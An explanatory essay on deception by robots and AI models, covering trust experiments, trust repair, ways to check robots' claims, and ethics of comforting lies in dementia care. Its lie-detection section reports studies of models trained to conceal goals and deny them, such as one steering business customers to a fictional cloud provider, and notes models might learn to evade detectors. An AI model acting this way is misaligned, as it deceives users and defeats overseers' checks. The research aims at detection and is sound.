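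In the other experiment, a robot denied its own mistake and blamed its human partner. The 14 participants afterwards entrusted it with fewer tokens in a game that measures trust. They also rated it as less trustworthy, friendly, kind and responsible. Their ratings of its intelligence did not change significantly, which suggests that they objected to its conduct rather than its competence. But with so few participants, the experiment could easily have missed a change in those ratings.

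The whack-a-mole robot that secretly evened out the wins was an exception. Its 24 players trusted it less when they went from an honest round to a deceptive one, and more when the order was reversed. When they learned the truth afterwards, they were no less willing to play again. The deception had lost them at most a point in a game, and some slower players liked the version that helped them.

### An expressive robot that makes mistakes

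Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues (2026), in *Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior*, found that a friendly manner could make a robot's errors more damaging to its reputation. They had 50 men talk with Pepper, the humanoid robot from the retirement-village study. Pepper gestured, nodded and made eye contact with half of them, and said the same things to the others while staying still.

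In Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes*, each man had three sessions with a robot. In every session he chose the most useful item for surviving on a desert island and ranked five paintings, and the robot tried to change his mind. The robot behaved well in the first two sessions. In the third, it interrupted him, made irrelevant remarks and gave illogical reasons for its choices.

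The men's reported trust fell sharply with both versions of the robot, and its influence on their decisions fell by more than half. Men who lost more trust in the expressive version also tended to follow its advice less, but this link was weaker when the robot stayed still. The expressive robot's errors also raised activity in brain regions that people use to work out what others intend. The researchers think the men treated the expressive robot's errors as bad manners and the motionless robot's errors as glitches.

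The men's levels of oxytocin, a hormone better known for its role in bonding, also rose during the errors. Higher levels were associated with lower trust when the robot was expressive, so Topoglu and colleagues interpret the rise as a sign of vigilance. The analysis linking brain activity to oxytocin, trust and decisions was exploratory.

None of the robot's errors was a deception, so the study supports only a cautious prediction about lies. If people judge an expressive robot as they would judge a person, they may be quicker to suspect it of bad intentions when it says something false. Some of the robot's lost influence may also be unrelated to trust, because an illogical argument should persuade people less whoever makes it. In *Why a friendlier robot loses your trust faster when It messes up* (2026), Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues add that all the participants were young men and that the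 study used only one robot design.

### What apologies can repair

The best overall estimate of how well robots can win back trust comes from a meta-analysis by Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert at the University of Michigan, described in *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust* (Hindi, 2025). The meta-analysis combined 22 studies with 3,763 participants and compared each repair strategy with making no attempt at repair. Apologies and explanations worked best, but Esterwood called the average effect "so small that it's not practically meaningful".

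*Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) cites evidence that an apology works best with an explanation, and that specific explanations work better than general ones. People also trust a robot more if it tries to fix the problem, even imperfectly, than if it does nothing. In *Would You Trust Me Now?* (2025), denial made people more uncomfortable than either an apology or compensation did.

*WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) cites research in which apologies, explanations and promises lost their effectiveness as a robot's failures accumulated. Trust fell more sharply when a robot broke a promise to improve than when it failed after a simpler attempt to repair trust. In an experiment summarised in *When Robots Say No* (2025), no repair strategy fully restored people's belief in a robot's integrity after several violations, though the next violation may have come too soon for trust to recover.

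How well trust recovers also depends on what people think caused the failure. In *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice*, Kox, Hennekens and colleagues (2025) had people follow a virtual partner, either human or robotic, through a simulated military mission. After leading them into a hazard, the partner said either that it had failed to detect the danger or that it had knowingly chosen the faster route. Saying it had missed the danger restored people's view of its ability, benevolence and integrity, but saying it had chosen the route restored only their view of its ability. It made no difference whether the partner was a human or a robot.

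This, together with the success of the bare apology in the driving study, gives makers an incentive to deceive owners a second time. A robot that misled its owner on purpose would win back more trust by falsely blaming a sensor fault than by telling the truth.

Repairing trust can also harm the owner. If an apology makes her stop checking while the robot is still right only 75 per cent of the time on busy evenings, she is worse off. If the robot truthfully explains when she needs to check, that can help her even if it doesn't restore her trust. For example, if it says "I skip the back burners when I have other jobs waiting", she can check on the 40 busy evenings and not on the rest.

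### Disbelieving true statements

Someone who has caught a robot saying something false may stop believing it when it is right. In the example of the 1,000 evenings, the owner loses 500 points because of the false reports. If she learns only that the robot has lied, and responds by checking the stove every evening, she loses 1,000 points to the checks.

That is tolerable when a check takes a minute. It would be much worse for a driver who had discovered the false police warning and then ignored a true warning of ice, because she couldn't check until she was already on the ice. An owner who ignores a true report that a burner is on and goes to bed makes the same mistake as one who believes a false report that it is off.

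There is less evidence for this kind of harm than for overreliance. Some comes from the experiment in which Jones and colleagues told people the correct answers. The assistant's fifth answer was true about half the time, whatever its record. People accepted a true fifth answer about 94 per cent of the time after four right answers, but only about half the time after four wrong ones. These figures are worked out from the published percentages and are rough, because each group had only about 20 people. The bad record did little to protect people from false answers, as they still accepted roughly three-quarters of them.

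People can also resist a robot's true statements when it has not deceived them. In *Can You Handle The Truth?* (Hellou, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2025), 98 people worked on a task with a robot in person. One version of the robot detected and corrected participants' false beliefs, while the other followed their incorrect instructions. The researchers expected people to place more trust in the robot that corrected them, but trust did not differ between the groups, and many people remained reluctant to accept that robot's input.

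This result seems to conflict with the finding that students deferred to an assistant that was always wrong. One difference is that those students were often unsure of the answer, whereas the people in this experiment had a definite belief that the robot contradicted. Jones and colleagues also found that the more confident people were, the harder they were to persuade. If the same holds at home, an owner who doesn't know whether the stove is on will probably believe the robot whether or not it is right, while one who clearly remembers turning the stove off may not listen when the robot correctly says a burner is still lit.

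## How can false statements about the world be detected?

If a robot's owner could tell which of its statements were false, she wouldn't have to either believe them all or check them all. She could judge a statement by how plausible it sounds and how the robot behaves, compare it with other evidence, or have someone examine the AI model that produced it. Each method misses some false statements that another might catch.

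### What listeners notice

A listener who can't see the facts can judge a statement only by what she already knows and by the speaker's manner. Salem and Sumi (2024), in *Deception detection in educational AI*, tested how well children do this. At a middle school in Hakodate, Japan, 22 students aged 14 and 15 listened in small groups to ten short talks by Furhat, a tabletop robot with an animated face. Eight of the talks were deceptive, two each using lying, paltering, pandering and bullshit. Half the students saw the robot with a human face and half with an anime face.

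Some of the talks were absurd. In one, Furhat said that Suriname, a tropical country in South America, was famous for its cold weather and that its people ate penguins for dinner. In another, it said that the people of Nagoya had become immune to a sugarcane allergy while fighting off an invasion of bears. The students then answered questions about whether the robot was telling the truth and whether they believed it completely. Most believed it, and all were surprised when the researchers revealed the deception at the end.

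The students' written comments suggest why. They had never heard of Suriname, so they had nothing to compare the robot's description with. One student doubted that anyone could eat a penguin. Another asked whether sugarcane juice really existed, which it does. Others responded to the invented stories with something true, such as "Aomori apples are great". A few familiar details may have made the rest of the stories easier to accept.

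Students were less likely to say they completely believed the robot when it had an anime face (p = 0.01), and one compared its sales pitch to telemarketing. Salem and Sumi therefore recommend anime faces as a protection against deception. The evidence is thin because only 11 students saw each face, the comparison pooled several answers from each student, and the human face was also more expressive. Only one of the ten talks contained true factual information, so the anime face may have made students more doubtful in general without making them better at telling true from false.

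### Noticing a falsehood but mistaking its cause

People are better at detecting false statements when they can see the facts for themselves. In 2010, Elaine Short, Justin Hart and colleagues ran an experiment at Yale in which students played 20 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against Nico, a humanoid robot modelled on an infant. Nico played fairly with some students. With others, it announced three times that it had won when it had lost or tied. A third group heard the same false announcements and also saw the robot change its hand to the winning sign. The researchers then asked the students whether anything about Nico's behaviour had seemed unusual.

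Both hands were in plain view, so students could easily tell when the robot's announcement was wrong. But they tended to attribute false announcements to a malfunction, and usually saw cheating only when the robot changed its hand. According to Hart's lecture slides in *CS 309 Autonomous Intelligent Robotics*, one of the researchers was controlling the robot, so the false announcements were as deliberate as the hand changes.

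The students reasonably mistook the robot's false announcements for a fault, since a robot that misreads hands will also announce wrong results. A fault is unlikely to make it switch to exactly the sign that wins. All three errors favoured the robot, but this was only weak evidence of deception, because a fault equally likely to favour either player would produce that pattern one time in eight. The chance of ten errors all favouring the robot would be about one in a thousand. Recording whom a robot's errors benefit may therefore provide evidence of a purpose that can't be detected from any single error.

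In other games, people can't see well enough to notice a false statement. The whack-a-mole robot changed the winner only among players who had responded within half a second, or within a second in another version. According to Esposito and colleagues, players struggled to tell its honest mode from its deceptive one. They became more suspicious when the robot switched from honest to deceptive announcements, but the most suspicious players also tended to agree that it was malfunctioning.

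*Smart Human, Smarter Robot* (Ullman, Leite and colleagues, 2014) tested whether people judge a cheating robot differently from a cheating person. In the study, 179 people watched videos of the board game *Battleship*, in which players call out shots at ships they can't see. One player, Kevin, was either a man or a small humanoid robot. Kevin either played fairly or moved a ship out of the line of fire and called the shot a miss.

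Cheating reduced trustworthiness ratings on a seven-point scale from 5.4 to 1.9 for the man and from 5.6 to 2.4 for the robot. It raised ratings of how intentional the behaviour seemed by 0.8 points for the man and 0.4 for the robot, though this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.09). The viewers could see Kevin move the ship, but his opponent sat behind a divider and heard only "miss". Someone who is in bed when a robot reports on the stove is in a position closer to the opponent's.

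### Building a tell into the robot

Robots don't get nervous, so the signs of nervousness that people often look for in a liar don't show whether a robot's statement is false. A robot may pause before answering because its internet connection is slow, and one that keeps steady eye contact does so because someone programmed it to.

Physical signs of lying are unreliable even in people. *RoboLeaks* cites research by Timothy Levine in which only a higher-pitched voice and wider pupils were particularly reliable indicators of lying, and notes that even these effects may disappear or reverse. Combinations of signs work better. In one study cited in *RoboLeaks*, body suits with motion sensors distinguished lies from truth with 74.4 per cent accuracy, but few people could take such measurements in everyday conversation.

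*RoboLeaks* (Esposito et al., 2025) proposes programming a robot to show signs of discomfort whenever it deceives someone. In the proposed experiment, a Furhat robot would help a student play *Mastermind*, a game about working out a hidden sequence of coloured pegs. In two versions, the robot would sometimes praise poor guesses. It would do this calmly in the first version, while in the second it would widen its eyes, blink 50 per cent more often, raise its pitch by 10 to 15 hertz on some words, repeat itself, and pause for 300 to 500 milliseconds. In a third version, it would give only honest feedback. Students would first meet the robot in a neutral state so that they knew how it normally behaved.

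The paper is a proposal and reports no results. Even if people learned to recognise the signs, the signs would reveal only statements that the robot's program had marked as false. If a broken sensor led a robot to say that a stove was off when it was on, the robot would not blink any faster. A manufacturer that wanted to deceive its customers would leave the signs out.

Esposito and colleagues predict that students will trust the deceptive robot more when it shows signs of discomfort, partly because it will seem more human. If so, someone who doesn't recognise the signs as a warning might trust the robot more while it is misleading her.

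### Checking a delivery

Comparing a statement with the world doesn't depend on the robot's manner. Suppose a hospital robot tells a nurse, "I delivered the noon antibiotic to room 12." She can break this claim into parts and look for evidence of each:

| Part of the claim | Evidence | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The robot was carrying the antibiotic | The pharmacy's barcode scan | Someone put the packet in the wrong drawer after scanning it |
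| The robot went to room 12 | Its location log | The robot's map has the wrong room numbers |
| The packet left the drawer | A weight sensor in the drawer | The packet fell on the floor |
| Someone received it | A colleague's scan at the bedside | She scanned the packet and then left it on a trolley |
| The antibiotic is in room 12 | The packet on the bedside table | Somebody else brought it |

Suppose the robot's map swaps rooms 12 and 21. The robot stops at room 21, where a visitor takes the packet. The robot's log shows a stop at room 12, and its drawer is 30 grams lighter. These records support the robot's statement, but there is no antibiotic in room 12. A bedside scan in room 21 or a look at the table in room 12 would reveal the error. The robot's report was honest but inaccurate, and the hospital needs to correct the map.

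Suppose instead that the map is right, but the robot never left the pharmacy and a colleague took the antibiotic to room 12. The packet is on the table, so checking only the final state of the room would miss the robot's false claim. The robot's location log shows that it never made the trip, but the log alone would not have revealed the earlier error in the map.

When a robot's statement matches its log but not the room, the robot probably sensed or recorded the room incorrectly. When the statement contradicts the log, the error arose after the robot recorded what happened. That might be a software fault, but deception becomes a more serious possibility.

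All the evidence in the table concerns delivery. To find out whether the patient took the antibiotic, the nurse would need to ask him or watch him take it. A robot could also mislead her without contradicting any record. If it delivered the dose at four o'clock, four hours late, and said only "The antibiotic is in room 12", the statement would pass every check.

### Missing and misleading records

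The same method works for software agents, whose tools usually leave more detailed records than a robot's motors do. OverclaimBench, for example, compares an agent's account of its work with the files it opened. But a missing record can make a true report look false. Some of the programs that Smyth and colleagues tested stored subagents' work separately, so the researchers had to collect those records to tell which files any agent had read. Otherwise, an honest agent that had delegated its reading would have seemed to be overclaiming.

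In the hospital, the record of a delivery might be missing because the wireless connection dropped or because the robot skipped the delivery. The missing record therefore doesn't prove that the robot's statement was false, but it gives the nurse a good reason to look in the room.

Some records are misleading, such as an "OK" status attached to a blank value. Sethi and colleagues had their model write an "OK" or "FAILED" line before each answer, which also works as a simple detector. When the model wrote "FAILED", the rest of its response was honest more than 99 per cent of the time. When it left the line out, it fabricated a value in 46 to 49 per cent of responses. A program could hold back any answer without the line.

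This detector relies on the model to report the failure, so it would be much weaker against a model with a reason to hide it. It also confirms only that the lookup failed. In some responses, the model correctly wrote "FAILED" and then gave a false reason for not answering.

AI models used as judges can struggle to detect false claims. Sethi and colleagues cite research in which no judge scored above 0.65 AUROC at detecting false claims of success. AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen false claim a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen true one. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect detector would score 1.

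### Shared faults and expensive checks

A second check helps most when it can fail for different reasons from the first. Suppose a hospital robot's drawer sensor misses one failed delivery in ten, and so does the bedside scanner. If their errors are independent, only one failed delivery in 100 will get past both. But if the second check is a screen that displays the drawer sensor's reading, one in ten will still go undetected. The screen may even give the nurse more confidence in a wrong reading.

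Some statements are hard to check later. If a robot says "I looked in at two o'clock and the patient was asleep", nothing in the room at three o'clock will show whether this was true. A camera could have recorded it, but the patient may not want to be filmed in bed.

For routine claims, the hospital could check a random sample. Suppose the robot reports 500 deliveries a month and 10 of the reports are false. If staff check each report with a probability of one in ten, they will make about 50 checks, and the chance of finding at least one false report is

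1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65 per cent

Doubling the number of checks raises this to 89 per cent. The sample has to be unpredictable, because a system that could tell when someone was going to check might be truthful only then. Even with a good sample, the hospital learns that it has a problem without identifying most of the patients who missed a dose.

### Reading a model's activations

Researchers can also look for signs of lying inside an AI model. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called *activations*. Researchers record these activations while the model makes honest and dishonest statements, then train a small classifier, called a *probe*, to tell the two apart.

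The simplest probe multiplies each activation, h, by a weight, w, and adds up the results with a constant, b:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

Training sets the probe's weights so that lies tend to score higher than honest statements. Researchers then set a threshold, often one that flags only 1 per cent of ordinary answers. If the probe has learned the right pattern, it tests honesty rather than accuracy, because it compares the model's statement with what the model represents as true.

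Follow-up questions can make a model's lies easier to detect. After a suspicious statement, researchers ask the model "Did you lie?" and check its yes-or-no answer with a probe, a classifier trained on the model's internal activations. Even if the model lies again, its activations may reveal the lie. In an older method, researchers ask 50 yes-or-no questions unrelated to the statement and look for a pattern in the probabilities the model assigns to "yes" and "no".

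In a newer variation, researchers ask the model "Did you respond truthfully?", insert "Yes" as its reply and record the probe's score, then do the same with "No". They use the difference between the two scores, which cancels out anything about the conversation that would raise or lower both.

### How well lie detectors work

In one of the best-known results from 2025, a team led by Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill reported a probe that caught at least 96 per cent of lies while flagging 1 per cent of honest answers. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, repeated the work at the AI Security Institute and found a discrepancy in how the published code set the threshold. After they corrected it, the probe caught 73.2 per cent of lies.

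They then tested several detectors on 31 models instructed to lie about trivia. They used only questions that a model answered correctly without such instructions, so it probably knew the truth. The detectors generally worked better on more capable models.

The results were much worse for 13 models that the researchers had trained to conceal something. One kind made up academic citations about AI safety and denied doing so. The table shows median *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of lies detected and the share of honest answers correctly judged honest. Guessing would score 0.5.

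| Detector | Models instructed to lie | Models trained to lie |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the statement | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the answer to "Did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

An AI judge that read the models' written reasoning scored 0.82 on the trained models. The comparison favours the judge because Cooney and colleagues had discarded any of these models' responses whose reasoning showed no clear sign of the hidden belief. The trained models were lying about their own behaviour, so the drop is only indirect evidence about lies about a stove or an antibiotic.

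Later in 2026, larger probes did much better. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, assembled 163,016 conversations, half of which contained a statement that the model had reason to know was false. A reader could identify nearly all of these falsehoods from the conversation or common knowledge, as when an assistant misreported the result of a tool it had just used. The researchers trained probes on these examples and tested them on lies that nobody could identify from the conversation alone.

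The test most relevant to deception about the world used 90 politically sensitive questions. Models from Chinese developers sometimes answer such questions truthfully and sometimes repeat official falsehoods. All four types of probe had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on every model but the smallest. But the test excluded answers that an AI judge found neither clearly truthful nor clearly deceptive, and such answers are common in ordinary conversation.

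Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested eight models with hidden goals, seven of which came from the earlier study. Their probe scored between 0.90 and 0.997 on five of them. A simpler method measured how strongly each model leaned towards admitting the lie when asked whether it had answered truthfully. It did about as well overall, with a median score of 0.913 compared with 0.908 for the probe. Much of the success on these models may come from asking a good follow-up question.

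*Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) notes that standard detectors often fail when the type of lie changes, especially if the transcript doesn't reveal the lie. Role play also makes detection difficult, because a model playing someone who thinks the Earth is flat may say something it represents as false without misleading anyone. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tests eight earlier probes on models playing characters who reject established facts.

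### When the system believes the falsehood

Even a perfect lie detector would not have flagged the false statement by the hospital robot that went to the wrong room, because the robot's map placed it at room 12 and nothing in its model contradicted the statement. It would also miss a false statement by a stove robot with a failed sensor. As Hollinsworth and colleagues write, "our probes can only be as accurate as the model's own belief".

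A model's beliefs can also depend on the situation. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud provider, but to behave normally with users of the free service. The probe caught 94 per cent of the model's denials of this goal to business customers, and wrongly flagged 2 per cent of honest ones. When the model made the same denial to free users, the probe flagged only 2 per cent. The researchers suggest that the model may not "believe" it has the goal when serving free users.

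Fabrication is harder to detect. A stove robot that invents a temperature may represent no other temperature as true, so a probe may find a contradiction only if the robot also claims to have measured it. The probes also miss misleading true statements, because Hollinsworth and colleagues designed them to detect only statements that a model believes are false. They should, however, flag a true statement that the model believes is false, like the prisoner's accidentally correct answer in Sartre's story.

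When a robot's language model is separate from its motor controller, a probe of the model's activations can examine only the information that reached the model. If the controller reported "movement complete" after the gripper slipped, the probe would classify the model's false report of success as honest. The robot's owner probably couldn't run the probe anyway, because companies seldom give customers access to a model's activations.

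These results also do not show how detectors would perform against a model that had learned to evade them. Cooney and colleagues did not train their models against the detectors, but they consider doing so an important next step. A manufacturer that rewarded its robot for passing a lie detector might get a more honest robot, or one whose lies no longer produced the pattern the detector measures.

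### Why most alarms may be false

A detector with good test results can still be wrong most of the time it raises an alarm. Suppose 2 per cent of a robot's statements are deceptive, and a detector catches 90 per cent of these but wrongly flags 5 per cent of honest statements. Out of 1,000 statements:

- 20 are deceptive, and the detector flags 18 of them.
- 980 are honest, and the detector flags 49 of them.

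The detector raises 67 alarms, of which 18 are right, or about 27 per cent. Honest statements are so much more common that a small share of them outnumbers nearly all the deceptive ones. In general, if a share r of statements is deceptive, and the detector catches a share d of these and wrongly flags a share f of the honest ones, the proportion of alarms that are right is

rd / (rd + f(1 − r))

The next table keeps r at 2 per cent and changes the detector:

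| Deceptive statements caught | Honest statements flagged | Alarms per 1,000 statements | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 67 | 27% |
| 100% | 5% | 69 | 29% |
| 90% | 1% | 28 | 65% |
| 94% | 2% | 38 | 49% |
| 73.2% | 1% | 24 | 60% |

Catching every deceptive statement barely raises the share of alarms that are right, while reducing the false alarm rate from 5 to 1 per cent more than doubles it. The last two rows use the results for the cloud-provider model and the corrected 2025 probe. The 2025 probe catches fewer lies, but its alarms are right more often. Both rows assume that the detectors would do as well in a home or hospital as in the tests, which is optimistic. Hollinsworth and colleagues warn that false positives may be a challenge in real use.

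An alarm that is right 27 per cent of the time can be a good reason to check a robot's statement, for example by looking at the stove, though it is a poor reason to accuse the robot of lying. Checking the 67 flagged statements would find 18 of the 20 deceptive ones, while checking 67 at random would find only one or two.

The owner can do better still if she knows when a false report would serve a purpose. In the earlier example of 1,000 evening reports, all 10 false ones came on the 40 evenings when the robot had other jobs waiting. If those reports were lies that the detector could recognise, the detector would raise 10 or 11 alarms on the busy evenings, 9 of them correct, and 48 false alarms on the other 960 evenings.

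Operators should still check some of the reports that a lie detector clears. A robot with a failed sensor can make a false report without lying, and the detector would pass that report as honest.

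## Is it ever right for a robot to give someone false information?

Suppose a woman with dementia asks her care robot where her husband is. He died six years ago, but the robot tells her that he is still alive, and she stops worrying. This is deception about the world, because the robot says something false to calm her. It also seems kind, and people who would never accept a lie about a stove might accept this one.

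Human carers face the same choice. Wang and colleagues describe a scale that Dresser proposed for dementia care, running from mild options to outright lies. The mildest are to distract someone or change the subject. A carer can also go along with a false belief, for example by not correcting a man who takes her for his office assistant. Dresser accepts outright lies only to protect someone from physical or psychological harm. The robot has a similar range of answers. It could say "He died six years ago", "He's alive", or "You're thinking about him. Tell me how you met."

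### Danaher's parity argument

Danaher thinks that whatever rules apply to a nurse who lies about the husband should also apply to a robot. This *parity argument* takes up only a few sentences of his article. In steps, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Whether it is right to deceive someone about the world depends on such things as what the person comes to believe, how this affects them and what purpose the deception serves.
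2. All of these can be the same whether a human or a robot does the deceiving.
3. The mere fact that a robot sends the signal makes no moral difference.
4. So if a lie would be wrong for a human, it would be wrong for a robot in the same circumstances, and if it would be right for a human, it would be right for a robot.

Danaher states the third premise and the conclusion but leaves the first two premises implicit. The second premise makes the conclusion useful, because if no robot were ever in the same circumstances as a nurse, we could infer nothing about what a robot should do from what a nurse should do.

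He cites experiments in which people gave results more weight when judging robots than when judging humans. In his view, the experiments don't undermine the argument, because they describe the attitudes people have rather than the ones they ought to have.

If it is wrong for the nurse to lie about the husband, it is wrong for the robot too, but the argument doesn't establish whether the lie is right.

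### How a robot's circumstances differ from a nurse's

A nurse decides what to say to one patient, while a manufacturer may decide for thousands. Suppose 10,000 people with dementia ask about a dead husband or wife, and a comforting lie is the right answer for 90 per cent of them. If a manufacturer programs every robot to lie, 1,000 people get the wrong answer. About the same number would get the wrong answer from 10,000 nurses who each used their own judgement and were right 90 per cent of the time.

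Scale does not make the robots' lies worse on this count, but their mistakes persist differently. A nurse who sees that her answer has upset a patient can try something else tomorrow, whereas the robots will fail the same 1,000 people every day until someone changes the software, though one update could then correct all the robots.

A robot may also understand less of what is going on than a person would. *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!* (Sharkey and Sharkey, 2020) gives the example of a robot that has to tell a child picking up scissors for a craft project from one about to poke them into a toaster. Language models follow conversations far better now than they did in 2020, but a robot may still not know what a nurse knows about a particular family. If the woman asks "Where's Tom?", she may believe that her husband is alive, she may know that he is dead and want to visit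 his grave, or she may mean her grandson.

Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose that if the woman believes her husband is alive, learning of his death would cause her 10 points of distress and the lie would cause none. If she doesn't believe it, the truth would do no harm, but the lie would confuse or insult her and cause 30 points. Let q be the probability that the robot has wrongly assumed she thinks he is alive. The lie is better than the truth when

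30q < 10(1 − q)

which means when q is below 25 per cent. Now suppose that changing the subject costs her 2 points either way, because it leaves her question unanswered. The lie is better than changing the subject only when 30q < 2, or when q is below about 7 per cent. A nurse who has known her for years might misread her 3 per cent of the time, and a robot 15 per cent. The lie would then be better than the truth for both of them, but only the nurse would do better to lie than to change the subject.

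The lie may also benefit people other than the woman. Calm residents need fewer staff at night, and families may be more likely to keep paying for a robot that never upsets anyone. Nurses' employers like quiet nights too, but a nurse can refuse to tell a lie that she thinks is bad for her patient. A robot can refuse only if its maker has designed it to, and the maker may benefit from the lie. If the maker would drop the lie once residents slept soundly without it, then it was using the lie to keep nights quiet.

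None of these differences refutes Danaher's third premise, because each would also count against a human in the same position. A nurse who barely knew the patient, worked from a script and earned a bonus for quiet nights should be just as wary of lying. But the differences mean that people can't justify a robot's lie simply by pointing out that a good nurse would tell it.

### What a companion owes its user

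Danaher returns to the question of higher standards using the philosopher Avishai Margalit's distinction between *thin* relations, such as buying something under a contract, and *thick* relations, such as those between friends or family. People in a thick relation share a history and owe each other loyalty. Danaher argues that a robot can enter into one if it shares someone's life, especially if its maker sells it as a companion. He thinks it then has a duty of loyalty that other moral considerations can't easily override.

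He developed this argument for robots that conceal what they can do, for example by secretly recording their users. But he says it could also apply to deception about the world, because someone whose companion constantly misdirects her may come to doubt the relationship. He thinks people are more likely to want robots to deceive outsiders for them, as a father might cover for a son who had vandalised something. The woman's robot might tell a persistent salesman that she is out.

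This changes which human the robot should be compared to more than it changes the rule. A robot that serves coffee should be as honest as a barista, while the woman's companion should be as loyal as a good friend. Loyalty doesn't settle whether the companion should lie to her about her husband, since a loyal daughter might do so for her mother's sake, but it does rule out lying to her for the company's sake. Danaher considers whether manufacturers could claim the robot's loyalty and rejects the idea, because the robot shares its experiences with the user and not with the manufacturers.

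Anyone who doubts that people can be friends with robots could reach a similar result through fiduciary duties, the duties of loyalty that professionals such as lawyers owe their clients. Danaher notes that these now cover only a narrow range of relationships, so the law would have to extend them to care robots.

### Lies that serve a greater good

In their chapter *White Lies and Silver Tongues*, Isaac and Bridewell argue that people should want robots to be able to deceive them. According to Danaher, they think robot deception is acceptable whenever it serves a greater good, which can include getting along with people.

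Their argument starts with politeness in ordinary conversation. A robot that always gave its full opinion of a friend's poem would be hard to live with.

In extreme cases, a robot could endanger people by telling the truth. Danaher gives the example of someone who lies to Nazi officials to protect Jews hiding in the basement. Most people would consider the liar a hero, and would presumably want a robot in the same house to lie as well.

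The basement example is a good argument against an absolute ban on lying, but it offers little support for the lie about the husband, because the person in the house deceives an enemy to save someone else, while the care robot deceives the person it is supposed to serve. "Greater good" is also a loose standard, since a care company could sincerely believe that quiet nights are good for everyone.

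Shim and Arkin defend a narrower kind of deception, in which the person deceived has to benefit. In their earlier work on types of robot deception, they argued that social robots should have this ability and would need a computational model to choose a deceptive action and when to take it. In *Other-oriented Robot Deception* (2016), they looked for situations in which a robot's deceptive feedback could help people. The lie to the Nazi officials would not qualify, because the officials gain nothing from it, and neither would a lie that only makes the night shift easier. The lie about the husband qualifies if it really helps the woman.

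Deception can help the person deceived. Cruz, Chen and colleagues, in *To Deceive or Not to Deceive*, cite a rehabilitation system that understated how much effort patients were making in their exercises. The patients tried harder and had better results. They presumably wanted to recover, and someone could tell them the truth after treatment and ask whether they minded. The woman with dementia may never be able to give an informed answer.

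### Vulnerable users

Sharkey and Sharkey argue that robot deception is wrong when it harms individuals or society, even if the deceiver meant well. They accept that some deception is harmless fun, and they cite evidence that robotic pets can improve vulnerable people's health. Cruz and colleagues therefore overstate their position when they describe them as opposing all deception by robots. Sharkey and Sharkey contrast their view with Robert Sparrow's, which is that an imaginary relationship with a robot is wrong in itself because people have a duty to see the world as it is.

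The Sharkeys worry most about young children and older people with cognitive impairments, who are least able to recognise an illusion. In some care homes, people with dementia have come to believe that therapy dolls are real babies, and have been willing to give up their own beds to the dolls. Someone in this position can't easily notice that a robot has misjudged her, so she can't correct it. The Sharkeys would therefore keep robots out of sensitive care work unless their makers could show that people benefited.

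But if dementia makes the woman forget each time that her husband has died, every honest answer may make her grieve as if she were hearing it for the first time. If the lie reliably spares her that grief, a test based on harm seems to favour it.

Whether the lie spares her distress is a factual question, and her initial relief is only part of the answer. Once she believes her husband is alive, she may wait at the window all afternoon, refuse to eat until he comes home, or wonder why he has abandoned her. A care home could compare residents' distress in the hours after a lie, a truthful answer and a change of subject.

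People in the early stages of dementia could be asked what they would want. Wang and colleagues point out that research on deception in dementia care mostly reflects the views of carers and researchers. In the few studies that did ask people with dementia, those people judged a lie by whether it was in their best interests.

### Damage to a culture of trust

Sætra thinks that even white lies have a downside. If a man always tells his partner that her outfit looks good, she may trust him in general but can no longer rely on his opinion of her outfits. If a care robot always gives comforting answers about the family, those answers stop being informative.

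People often trust a robot less after it deceives them, and Sætra suspects that they could come to trust other people less too. He is also concerned that, over a much longer period, widespread deception could favour people who respond less to social signals, because they would be harder to exploit.

The first of these effects may not apply to the woman, who may forget the question and the answer. It could still apply to her daughter, who overhears the lie and then wonders whether to believe the robot when it says her mother ate lunch. Sætra mentions research that distinguished trust in someone's goodwill from trust in their honesty and found that well-meant lies can increase trust in certain games. The daughter may therefore believe that the robot means well but still doubt what it says about lunch.

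The evidence for damage to a whole culture is much weaker. Sætra presents the spread of distrust from robots to people as a subject for future research. Human carers already tell lies like this one, so a robot would be continuing an existing practice, though it could do so on a larger scale. A care home could protect the daughter's trust, though not her mother's, by telling families exactly which questions the robot may answer falsely and giving them a truthful record of everything else.

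### What people approve of

The story about the husband comes from the experiment by Rosero and colleagues. Roughly a third of their 498 participants read about a care robot that tells Maria, an elderly woman, that her dead husband is alive. The others read about a robot in a shop that claims to be in pain while moving a heavy object, or a housekeeping robot that secretly records guests in a rented home. They rated their approval from −100 to +100 and explained how they would justify what the robot did:

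| What the robot did | Average approval | Gave a common justification | Said it was unjustifiable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said the husband was alive | +22.7 | 98 people | 10 people |
| Feigned pain | −39.3 | 45 people | 38 people |
| Recorded secretly | −74.6 | 38 people | 58 people |

Of the 98 people who gave a common justification for the lie to Maria, 64 said it prevented harm and 34 said it spared her feelings.

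Participants disagreed a great deal. Their ratings averaged +22.7 but had a standard deviation of 59.4, which is possible only if at least 9 per cent of participants gave a negative rating, and the true share was probably much higher. When Rosero and colleagues asked participants which behaviour they had been thinking about, only about 64 per cent explicitly named the lie. Some of the others may have been rating the robot's care for Maria in general.

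### Why one story per type is not enough

These results don't show that people generally approve of lies about the world, because each type of deception appeared in only one story and the stories differed in other ways that could explain participants' answers. The lie to Maria was meant to comfort her. The feigned pain left another worker to do the robot's job, and many people thought the secret recording served the owner of the property. Participants may have judged each deception by who benefited and who was harmed, not by whether it was about the world or the robot.

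Different stories could easily reverse the order. A robot might tell Maria that her husband was alive so that she would keep paying for his phone. Another might pretend to be tired to persuade an exhausted patient to rest, and a third might secretly record a patient to detect falls. People might well condemn the first robot and approve of the other two.

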